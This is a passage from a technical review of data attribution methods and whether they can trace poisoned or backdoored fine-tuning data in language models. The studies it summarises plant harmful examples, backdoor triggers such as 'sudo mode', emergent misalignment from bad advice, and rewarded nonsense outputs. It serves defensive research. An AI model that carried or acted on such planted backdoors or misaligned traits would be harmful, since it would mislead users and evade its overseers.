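For ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million would be too small to detect among changes of that size.

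Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. They traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources. Two are real errors: the formula assumes that effects grow in a straight line, and practical methods only approximate the inverse Hessian. For most networks, these were at least ten times smaller than the other three, which come from comparing the estimate with the wrong experiment:

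- Retraining usually starts from fresh random parameters, and a neural network may then end up at a different minimum. Influence functions describe changes near the current one.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values, while ordinary retraining lets them move freely.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.

The question that influence functions do answer, according to Bae and colleagues, is which parameters θ minimise

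D(θ, θˢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ are the trained parameters, and D measures how far the new predictions on the training data depart from the trained model's predictions. The middle term rewards doing worse on z, so the objective favours unlearning z while changing as little else as possible. The paper calls the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the true effect on MNIST.

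| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so many of the smaller correlations could be due to chance. The difference between the last column and the others is still striking. But the PBRF is by design the quantity that the formula approximates, so a high correlation shows that the calculation is accurate, not that the result is useful.

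The PBRF is a reasonable guide for checking labels, because an example that the model can easily unlearn without changing its other predictions may well have a wrong label. But for someone who plans to delete suspicious data and train a new model from scratch, the relevant correlations are those in the first column, which are close to zero.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They note that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. On MNIST, they found that the loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum, although the formula assumes that it stays there. They conclude that the checking procedure may cause the apparent fragility. On larger networks, though, their results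 agree with those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation was significant only for a small network on MNIST and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Influence estimates can find flipped labels even in networks where they fail to predict the effect of retraining, because a large gradient is often enough to expose a flipped label. Bae and colleagues point out that researchers turned to tests with corrupted examples partly because the estimates matched retraining so poorly, and that such indirect tests make it hard to improve the estimates.

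Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples, whose effects are easier to measure. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* similarly trained models on 100 random halves of the data. For each test image, it added up the influence scores of the training examples in each half and checked how well the sums predicted the models' outputs. The average rank correlation was 0.50 on MNIST, 0.47 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.46 on photographs of flowers and 0.43 on photographs of food. These correlations are moderate, but this method tests the influence scores between different examples, which self-influence does not measure.

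## Can attribution methods trace bad behaviour to the poisoned examples?

Tracing bad behaviour means starting from a query, an output that someone wants to explain, and looking for the training examples that caused it, whereas finding wrong labels only requires ranking the training data. On language models, gradient-based methods have mostly done badly at tracing when poisoned examples make up a few per cent of the data. They have done better on data that is half or entirely bad, where researchers judged the rankings by retraining.

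### Why poison is harder to find than wrong labels

Unlike randomly flipped labels, which conflict with the rest of the data, poisoned examples follow a consistent pattern. If 150 pictures share a trigger and a wrong label, the model soon learns to associate the two, and its loss on each picture falls almost to zero. The gradients for those pictures shrink with the loss, which lowers their influence scores.

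In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested four attribution methods on a task they designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained 30 networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always answered "airplane", so the zeros clearly caused that answer. Yet none of the four methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training examples for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

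As in logistic regression, an example's gradient contains a factor that approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the label the example was given. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for a model with a single output and the usual loss functions, this factor always shrinks as the loss falls. They call the resulting reduction in influence scores the low-loss penalty.

The dot product of two gradients is the cosine between them times both lengths. Suppose a poisoned example's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's, with a cosine of 0.9, but has a length of only 0.001, while a clean example's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 and a length of 0.1. Leaving out the query's length, which is the same in both cases, the poisoned example scores 0.0009 and the clean one 0.005. The clean example ranks higher even though its gradient is almost unrelated to the query's.

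The remedy is to divide every gradient by its own length, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call renormalization. In the version of TracIn that scores every training example at every checkpoint, this gives, up to a constant,

GAS(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z, θᵢ), ∇L(q, θᵢ))

With renormalization, all the methods consistently filled the top five with zeros. The researchers scored whole rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of examples that are poisoned. Renormalization raised the AUPRC by up to 25 times. Using checkpoints from throughout training also helped, as it did with flipped labels on CIFAR-10.

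A cosine no longer estimates the effect of removing an example, because an example with a longer gradient moves the model more. To test whether this matters, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked test images from unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For every fraction of the data they tried, removing examples by the renormalized rankings caused at least as many errors on the chosen images as using the original rankings.

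One proposed method can also search for poisoning before anyone has seen a bad output. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs each of them to have a strong influence on the target, while an ordinary prediction has many weak influences. The method therefore flags test inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples.

### Harmful examples and triggers in language models

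In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported the first broad negative result on language models. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. (These counts of harmless examples come from the paper's results; its text gives different ones.) The fine-tuning clearly corrupted the models, raising the rate of harmful answers to new harmful requests from under 1% to about 90%, even when the harmful examples were in the minority.

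In a related experiment, the models learned to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger such as "sudo mode". The data contained one, three or five different triggers. A correct ranking would put the examples with the same trigger as the query at the top.

The researchers tested three influence methods: the plain product of gradients, LiSSA, and DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with less computation. They compared these with representation similarity, which takes the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each example and ranks the examples by how similar that state is to the query's. Representation similarity does not use gradients.

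Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example is of the right kind. Coverage is the share of the top c examples that are of the right kind, where c is the number of such examples in the training data. Each cell below gives accuracy, then coverage, in per cent, with the range over the three influence methods.

| Test | Llama-2, influence | Llama-2, similarity | Mistral, influence | Mistral, similarity |
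|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% harmful | 93–95; 59–66 | 98; 98 | 83–93; 43–52 | 100; 98 |
| 25% harmful | 29–53; 24–34 | 98; 50 | 8–35; 27–28 | 98; 48 |
| 8% harmful | 0–7; 13–14 | 98; 51 | 10–21; 10–11 | 96; 16 |
| One trigger | 72–73; 73–76 | 100; 100 | 79–82; 73–79 | 100; 98 |
| Three triggers | 33–52; 21–35 | 100; 99 | 31–39; 28 | 100; 95 |
| Five triggers | 26–43; 25–27 | 100; 91 | 16–20; 18–19 | 96; 89 |

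In the first three rows, a random ranking would score about 50%, 25% and 8% on both measures. The coverage of the influence methods on Mistral is close to chance in all three rows. On Llama-2 with 8% harmful data, their accuracy is below chance, so something systematically pushed harmless examples to the top. Chance probably also falls as the number of triggers grows. If the refusals without a trigger form one more group of the same size, chance is 50%, 25% and 17%, and the influence methods scored little better than 17% on Mistral with five triggers.

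Representation similarity had nearly perfect accuracy, and the paper describes its identification rate as nearly 100% in all settings, but its coverage was much lower when harmful examples were rare. On Mistral with 8% harmful data, the top-ranked example was almost always harmful, but on average only about three of the top 20 were. The method would therefore work well for finding one example of where an answer came from, but deleting the top 20 would remove about 17 harmless examples and leave about 17 harmful ones in the data.

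Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure of influence functions, one of which is approximation error. They argue that when the Hessian H has low rank, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, which leaves only the product of gradients. The experiments fit this, since LiSSA usually scored almost the same as the plain product. But the argument requires H to be small compared with λ, which low rank doesn't guarantee. Low rank means the loss is flat in most directions, but the gradients of training examples lie mainly in the directions where it curves. LiSSA also ran for only 10 steps, which may be too few for the Hessian to have much effect.

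The researchers also blame uncertain convergence. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, and their accuracy fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, while that of representation similarity stayed high. The low-loss penalty could be part of the reason, since fine-tuning on the mixed data ran for up to 50 passes, but it's unclear whether it was because they didn't test a cosine version of the influence methods.

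The explanation they consider most fundamental is that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and hardly changed its rate of harmful answers. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved them the same distance, but the rate rose by 91 percentage points. This shows that distance alone does not indicate how much behaviour has changed. But an influence function also uses the direction of the change, through its product with the query's gradient, and two moves of equal length can point in different directions.

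### Later tests with small shares of poison

The same group combined internal states with gradients in a method called representation gradient tracing, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested on three language models. For each example, let h be the internal state at the last token of the prompt, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response. The vector h summarises the prompt, and g indicates how the state would have to change for the model to begin that response. The score is the cosine between the joined vectors:

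score(z, q) = cos([h(z), g(z)], [h(q), g(q)])

The researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, or 5%. In one test, the poisoned examples contained harmful answers. In the other, each had the trigger "TY" before an ordinary instruction, followed by a response with altered sentiment. The poisoned models showed the planted behaviour on at least 99% of test items. The table gives the AUPRC over the three models. A random ranking would score about 0.05.

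| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Representation gradient tracing | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, and its lead over TracIn on harmful answers supports renormalization. Part of the benefit comes from removing a bias towards short responses. A model's loss on a response is averaged over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product favours them whatever they contain. This bias might also explain why harmless examples ranked highest in the 2024 study. But LESS did barely better than chance on the backdoor, where the poisoned examples are ordinary instructions apart from the trigger and the tone of the response. Renormalization doesn't help much if the gradients of poisoned and clean examples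 point in similar directions.

The main comparison leaves out plain representation similarity, which performed best in the 2024 study. Li and colleagues did test the two parts of their score separately on harmful answers, and the combination performed better than either part alone.

Influence functions did much better when the poison was a false fact. In 100 of 1,000 examples, the researchers replaced silver (Ag) with sodium (Na). On average, 7.6 to 9.8 of the 10 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, depending on the model. In the top 100, only 35 to 43 were.

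Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution on language models, made the poison rarer still. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, and ranked the data against a whole set of unsafe examples held out from training instead of a single output. In a harder version, the harmless data included look-alikes, such as toxic requests that the model's training response refuses. These are the AUPRC scores for two Llama models:

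| Method | 1B | 1B, with look-alikes | 8B | 8B, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.61 | 0.33 | not run | not run |

A random ranking would score about 0.01, so even the gradient product is very informative here. Cosines again beat products. The look-alikes lowered every attribution method's score, and representation similarity on the larger model dropped the most. These methods can score a refused request and a granted one similarly, although the two train the model to behave in opposite ways.

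WildGuard, a ready-made classifier for harmful text, scored 0.83 without the look-alikes and 0.82 with them, and it does not use the model under study. Attribution therefore adds little when someone already knows what kind of bad data to look for and has a good classifier for it. Attribution would be more useful for behaviour that no classifier covers, such as a response to an arbitrary trigger.

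Representation similarity doesn't always perform best. In another part of the benchmark, Jiao and colleagues altered the names in factual statements, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that methods could no longer find the source by matching words. On the smallest model, Pythia-1B, gradient cosine placed 49% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 38% for representation similarity. On the 8B model, both methods placed 63%.

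In image classifiers, the failure of gradient methods can be just as severe. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed each label to the next class. Every class had its own pattern, so each query had 50 matching poisoned images. Representation similarity put 98.5% of them in its top 50. The gradient product found 1.0%, TRAK 0.9% and influence functions with EK-FAC 5.8%, compared with 1.1% for a random ranking. (That figure suggests that the methods searched only the 5,000 or so images with one label.)

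Influence functions still often ranked a poisoned image at or near the top, so high accuracy with low coverage isn't unique to representation similarity. The researchers' own method, which found all 50, scores each training example by how much more uncertain a simplified model of the network would be about the query without that example. It uses gradients of the network's output rather than its loss, and these don't vanish when the network fits an example well.

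### Ranking the data behind emergent misalignment

The more favourable results concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad data from a narrow domain makes it misbehave broadly. A model trained on bad medical advice may start to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Looking for training examples that resemble the query is less promising here, because a plan for revenge has little surface similarity to the wrong answer to a maths problem that may have led to it.

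Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with a measure of the trait they want to explain. Let a(q) be the model's internal state at some layer when it processes the query q, and let v be a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The strength of the trait is v·a(q), and the influence of a training example z on it is

I_v(z) = ∇(v·a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

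where the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. The idea is that an ordinary influence function credits training examples for anything that makes the query's exact wording more likely, including its topic and style, while this version credits them only for strengthening the trait.

The formula is as slow to compute as an ordinary influence function, so the paper derives cheaper versions. Leaving out H, and then ignoring how the parameters connect the internal states of the two examples, reduces the score to the product of v and the gradient of L(z) with respect to the internal state. That gradient reflects the gap between what the model would have written and what the training example contains. Replacing it with an actual difference in internal states gives the Projection Difference,

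v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the training prompt, y the training response and y′ the model's own response. This last step is a plausible substitution, not a strict derivation. The Vector Filter drops y′ as well and uses just v·a(x, y). For 1,000 examples, the Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four data sets. Half of each data set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school maths. The team then ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained models for evil or sycophancy.

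Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, the model trained on the full data had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every data set. The methods that need less compute were competitive on opinions and medical advice, but the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the model's internal state when processing it may be largely unrelated to v, even if training on it has an effect.

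Kowal and colleagues also got good results in a small backdoor experiment. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text after a trigger, then used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after this training and find new ones. When they ranked the training data by influence on the new features, they achieved an AUPRC of up to 0.95 without specifying the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

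In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues studied which examples do the most damage when all the training data is bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 general test questions were misaligned. To build the query, they took ten answers to each question, had a judge model score them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. This largely cancels out features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English.

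Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% that influence functions with EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. The researchers ran each condition with 12 combinations of random starts and data orders. They also tested rankings by training loss and by length, a control that many label-flipping studies lack, and found that these rankings predicted almost nothing.

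One of the highest-ranked examples advises a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to avoid courses and spend six months watching home renovation shows. A low-ranked one recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer who asked for advanced training. The influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these properties had less effect than choosing them by influence. The ranking also depends partly on the model. Choosing examples with other models' scores usually changed OLMo's misalignment rate less than using its own scores, and some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings.

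### How both sets of results can hold

The studies differ in their queries. In the 2024 tests, each query was a single output, whose gradient mixes the harmful content with the topic and the phrasing. Paulo and colleagues contrasted hundreds of good and bad answers. Jiao and colleagues used a whole reference set in DATE-LM, which may be why gradient methods did fairly well there even though poison was rarer than in either study by Li and colleagues. But Kowal and colleagues found little difference between using one query and averaging five, so the number of queries can't be the whole explanation.

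The share of poison matters even if the ranking method works equally well in every data set. Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on half good and half bad advice. On that data, EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.917, meaning that a randomly chosen bad example outranked a randomly chosen good one 91.7% of the time. If the scores of good and bad examples follow two bell curves of equal width, their centres are about two standard deviations apart, and a cut-off that catches half the bad examples also catches 2.5% of the good ones. The table shows how many of the caught examples would be bad.

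| Share of bad examples in the data | Share of caught examples that are bad |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 8% | 63% |
| 1% | 17% |

The same ranking looks excellent when half the data set is bad and poor when only 1% is poisoned. But the share of poisoned examples can't explain why gradient methods sometimes performed at or below chance. The low-loss penalty, response length and the similarity between poisoned and clean examples are more likely causes.

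The Hessian approximation seems to matter least, although the studies of emergent misalignment used a better one (EK-FAC) than the 2024 study did (LiSSA and DataInf). Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient cosine, which uses no Hessian. In DATE-LM, EK-FAC did worse than gradient cosine, and in the test by Tailor and colleagues it found only 5.8% of the poisoned images.

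Changing the measure of success can reverse the ranking of the methods. Tailor and colleagues ran a second test on CIFAR-10 without poison. They removed the highest-ranked images, retrained the network, and counted how many test images it got wrong. TRAK, which had found almost none of the poisoned images, came very close to the best methods. In the half-good, half-bad data, WildGuard told good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment slightly more. Finding bad examples is therefore a different task from finding the examples that most affect the model, and a method can be good at only one of them.

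The retraining results are less encouraging for data cleaning than they look, because removing the top-ranked examples may leave enough harmful ones for the model to relearn the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the bad career advice, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. In the 2024 study, 20 harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. A method for removing poison therefore needs to find a high proportion of the harmful examples as well as rank the most damaging ones first.

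## Did the method find the cause or a side effect of the corruption?

An attribution method can rank the planted examples first without detecting what the model learned from them. Corrupting the data usually changes other things. The planted examples may have unusually large gradients, be shorter than the rest, be easier for the model to predict, or share words with the query. A method that responds to only one of these differences will pass the test but fail on data that lack that difference.

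### Rewarding a nonsense word

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal presents BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for this problem. The planted behaviour, described in the first section, is answering "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few written examples introduced it to the model, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, known as rollouts, and the training program makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The attribution method therefore has to search the model's own past responses.

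The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt (four in this case) and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage Aᵢ and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

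Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, first on ten written examples of the behaviour and then with 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A method should find the rollouts that received this bonus.

The leave-out retraining described in the first section suggests that these rollouts mattered, since removing them weakened the behaviour in all three runs and removing random others did not. That check used a closely matched earlier setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training. In the first run, removing the rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35 percentage points, but about 65% still produced it, which shows how much the written examples had already taught the model.

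### Large gradients

In the first experiment, every rollout in a training step got the same score, based on the gradient of the whole step. If N rollouts earned the bonus, precision is the share of the N top-ranked rollouts that earned it. The last method in the table is a negative control that ranks steps by the size of their gradient and uses no information about the planted word.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
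|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All four methods scored more than four times chance, and in two of the three runs the control did best.

In the first run, the control scored 0.422, far above the chance level of 0.094, since about 1,510 of the 16,000 rollouts earned the bonus. All 1,510 came from the first 200 steps, where they made up 47.2% of the 3,200 rollouts. Someone who knew only when the bonus applied could therefore pick rollouts from those steps at random and score 0.472, higher than every method in the table. When Nautiyal ranked only the rollouts from those steps, the control scored 0.466, slightly below the new chance level of 0.472. In that ranking, no method was more than about 0.03 above chance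 in any run.

The bonus enlarges gradients regardless of what it rewards. It went to only some responses in a group, so their rewards differed and their advantages were nonzero. The methods had detected that training was changing the model during those steps, but not what the model was learning.

The near-chance results aren't strong evidence against the methods. All the rollouts in a step shared one score, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.582 in the first run.

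### Fluency, and results that reverse

To compare individual responses, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each one. The training logs didn't include the original responses' text, so Nautiyal used new responses from copies of the model saved at step 100. Nautiyal then measured how often a response with the planted word ranked above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is the rate expected by chance.

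In the third run, the gradient cosine scored 0.652, or 0.669 after subtracting each group's average gradient. Gradient size scored 0.721. A fluency baseline, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of its response, scored 0.724. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it had a low probability. Fluency could therefore predict which responses contained the word without any information about the word itself.

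Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. The new target was the gradient for a sentence containing the planted word minus the gradient for the same sentence with a neutral word instead. "Direction" below means the cosine with this target.

| Score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

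The three runs differed only in their random seed, yet size worked and direction didn't in the first, while direction worked and size didn't in the second. Even within the second run, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than chance, when the test used a fresh set of responses from the same model. A researcher with only one run and one set of responses could have published either conclusion, with a confidence interval that seemed to support it.

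BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. Because the model had a supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning alone did not create the behaviour. The results show how easily a single run can mislead, but not that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally.

### The evidence may be in a few words

One positive result held in all three runs. Nautiyal compared the gradient at the planted word alone with a target built from places where the model had used the word in its own responses, and the cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When the target instead put the word at the start of a reply, where it seldom belonged, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111.

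The success is modest, because gradients for the same word in similar contexts should agree to some extent. It suggests that the signal exists but gets lost in summing the gradients over a whole response. It doesn't show that the method can find the rewarded rollouts.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give stronger evidence for this. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers. In one test, each function had 50 documents, and the training data also contained many distractors that imitated the format of the test questions but described other functions. The plain gradient product placed only 1% of the correct documents in its top 50.

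Two changes solved the problem. The first was to score a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. The second was to replace the usual loss, −log p, with −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives the correct token. The gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The factor 1 − p causes the low-loss penalty described in the previous section. It makes the gradient 100 times smaller for a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence. Using only the top ten tokens raised the share of correct documents found to 30%, changing the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

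This remedy is well suited to a fact about an invented function, because the fact fits in a few tokens. It may help less with a behaviour such as flattery, which can be spread over a whole response.

### Shared words and short sentences

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model. It did well throughout the same benchmark because every invented function had a unique name. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient methods miss links that are plain in the text. It also means that a method can score high on this benchmark without any information about what the model learned. In DATE-LM, where Jiao and colleagues broke the word overlap by altering names consistently, BM25 no longer beat the attribution methods.

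Sindlinger and colleagues found partial matches when they looked for the sources of facts in models trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. These groups overlap with the 22% that were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame renormalization, which divides every gradient by its length. This corrects a bias towards large gradients but can introduce another by giving a single name great weight in a very short text.

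They reduced such effects by subtracting each training sentence's influence on a false version of the query from its influence on the true version. If the versions differ only in the property under study, most of what they share cancels out. This subtraction was necessary for some grammatical constructions, because ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone did not find the relevant data.

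Sentences with only one of the names may still be real causes. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned just one, and retrained the Wikipedia model. Its accuracy on the facts covered by its training data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it must have been getting most of its correct answers from something else, such as general patterns in which names are likely answers.

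### Finding examples and predicting their removal

Retrieving the planted examples and predicting the effect of removing them are different standards. *TRAK* (2023) used a benchmark in which the right answers are the abstracts that state a given fact. BM25 was much better than TRAK at retrieving these abstracts. But removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the benchmark's own right answers, possibly because models combine facts. A model can learn that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt, although neither text states that fact.

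*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found a similar disagreement between the two standards in an 8-billion-parameter model, although they agreed more closely as models improved.

Near-duplicates of the query are the simplest case of disagreement. If the training data contain several, all of them are correct retrievals, but removing one changes almost nothing, as with the duplicate pictures in the section on influence functions. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that in a simplified setting, where one example is enough to cover each kind of data, removing any example that has at least one equivalent has exactly zero effect. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that removing even the only exact copy of the query may have little effect if the other training data already lead the model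 to the same answer.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect by training 1,000 language models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Including a record lowered the loss on that record by an average of 1.410 if it was unique, but only 0.495 if it had four near-duplicates. The mean for duplicated records was above zero partly because some of the random halves contained none of the other copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers to duplicated questions about five times as well as the answers to unique ones, according to a measure of text overlap. Models can therefore strongly memorise a record even when removing it alone has little effect, and the remedy is to remove all the copies together.

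Clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones can cause the opposite error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, about a tenth of them poisoned. The poisoning made the model give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Another tenth of the examples contained the same trigger in other contexts, with correct answers. The table shows how often the attack worked after the researchers removed 500 examples and retrained the model.

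| Removed examples | Share of the poison removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| All the poison | 100% | 5.0% |
| Harmless examples with the trigger | 0% | 81.1% |
| Top-ranked by TracIn, using the answer's raw score | 84% | 5.3% |
| Top-ranked by TRAK, using the answer's margin | 20% | 79.7% |
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |

Representation similarity picked the harmless look-alikes about twice as often as a random choice would, even though removing them had no effect. The table also shows that the amount of poison a method finds is not proportional to how much removing its picks weakens the backdoor. TRAK found nearly twice as much poison as a random choice would, but removing its picks had almost no benefit. Removing the examples TracIn picked eliminated the backdoor almost completely, although TracIn missed a sixth of the poison.

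TracIn's success depended on the quantity the researchers used it to explain. With the usual choice, the loss on the whole response, it found only half the poisoned examples. The planted answer is a small part of the response, so this loss mostly reflects the accompanying explanation.

Retraining is noisy. LESS with the ordinary loss found about 11% of the poison, no more than random selection would. But average attack success after removal fell to 62%, with a wide spread over three runs. The most likely explanation is that one of the retrained models happened not to learn the backdoor properly. Someone who retrained only once and got that model would have wrongly concluded that LESS had removed the backdoor.

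### Influence as a hypothesis test

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues build this randomness into the definition of influence. Imagine training a model many times with an example and many times without it, and recording the loss on a query each time. If one can easily tell the two sets of losses apart, the example is influential. If α is the share of runs with the example that a test mistakes for runs without it, and β is the share of the opposite mistakes, the influence is

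μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A test that is wrong 16% of the time in each direction gives a μ of about 2, which means that the two sets are about two standard deviations apart.

The average gain in accuracy doesn't always show which bad example to remove. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

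Training hundreds of models for every example would take far too much computing, so the method uses a single run. At many points during training, it measures how closely the query's gradient matches the gradients of random batches, with and without the example, and compares the two sets of measurements. This relies on the large assumption that variation within one run can substitute for variation between runs.

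The method was only about as good as TracIn at finding wrong MNIST labels. In a harder experiment on sentiment, Panda and colleagues added 50 subtly negative examples about either Joe Biden or abortion to the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which made the model choose negative answers more often. The top 20% of the new method's ranking contained more than 60% of the Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS. Its scores also varied 64% less across three runs.

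Consistency doesn't prove that a score measures influence, since a ranking by length would also be the same in every run. One of the paper's own examples also doesn't quite fit the theory. A poisoned story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with the new method and 0.04 with LESS, but the averages of the two sets of measurements were close, and the high score came from a long tail on one side. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, which would give the same μ at every threshold. The method takes the largest μ over all thresholds, so a few extreme measurements can produce a high score by chance. Running it on examples known to have no effect would show how often that happens.

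### When no small group of examples is responsible

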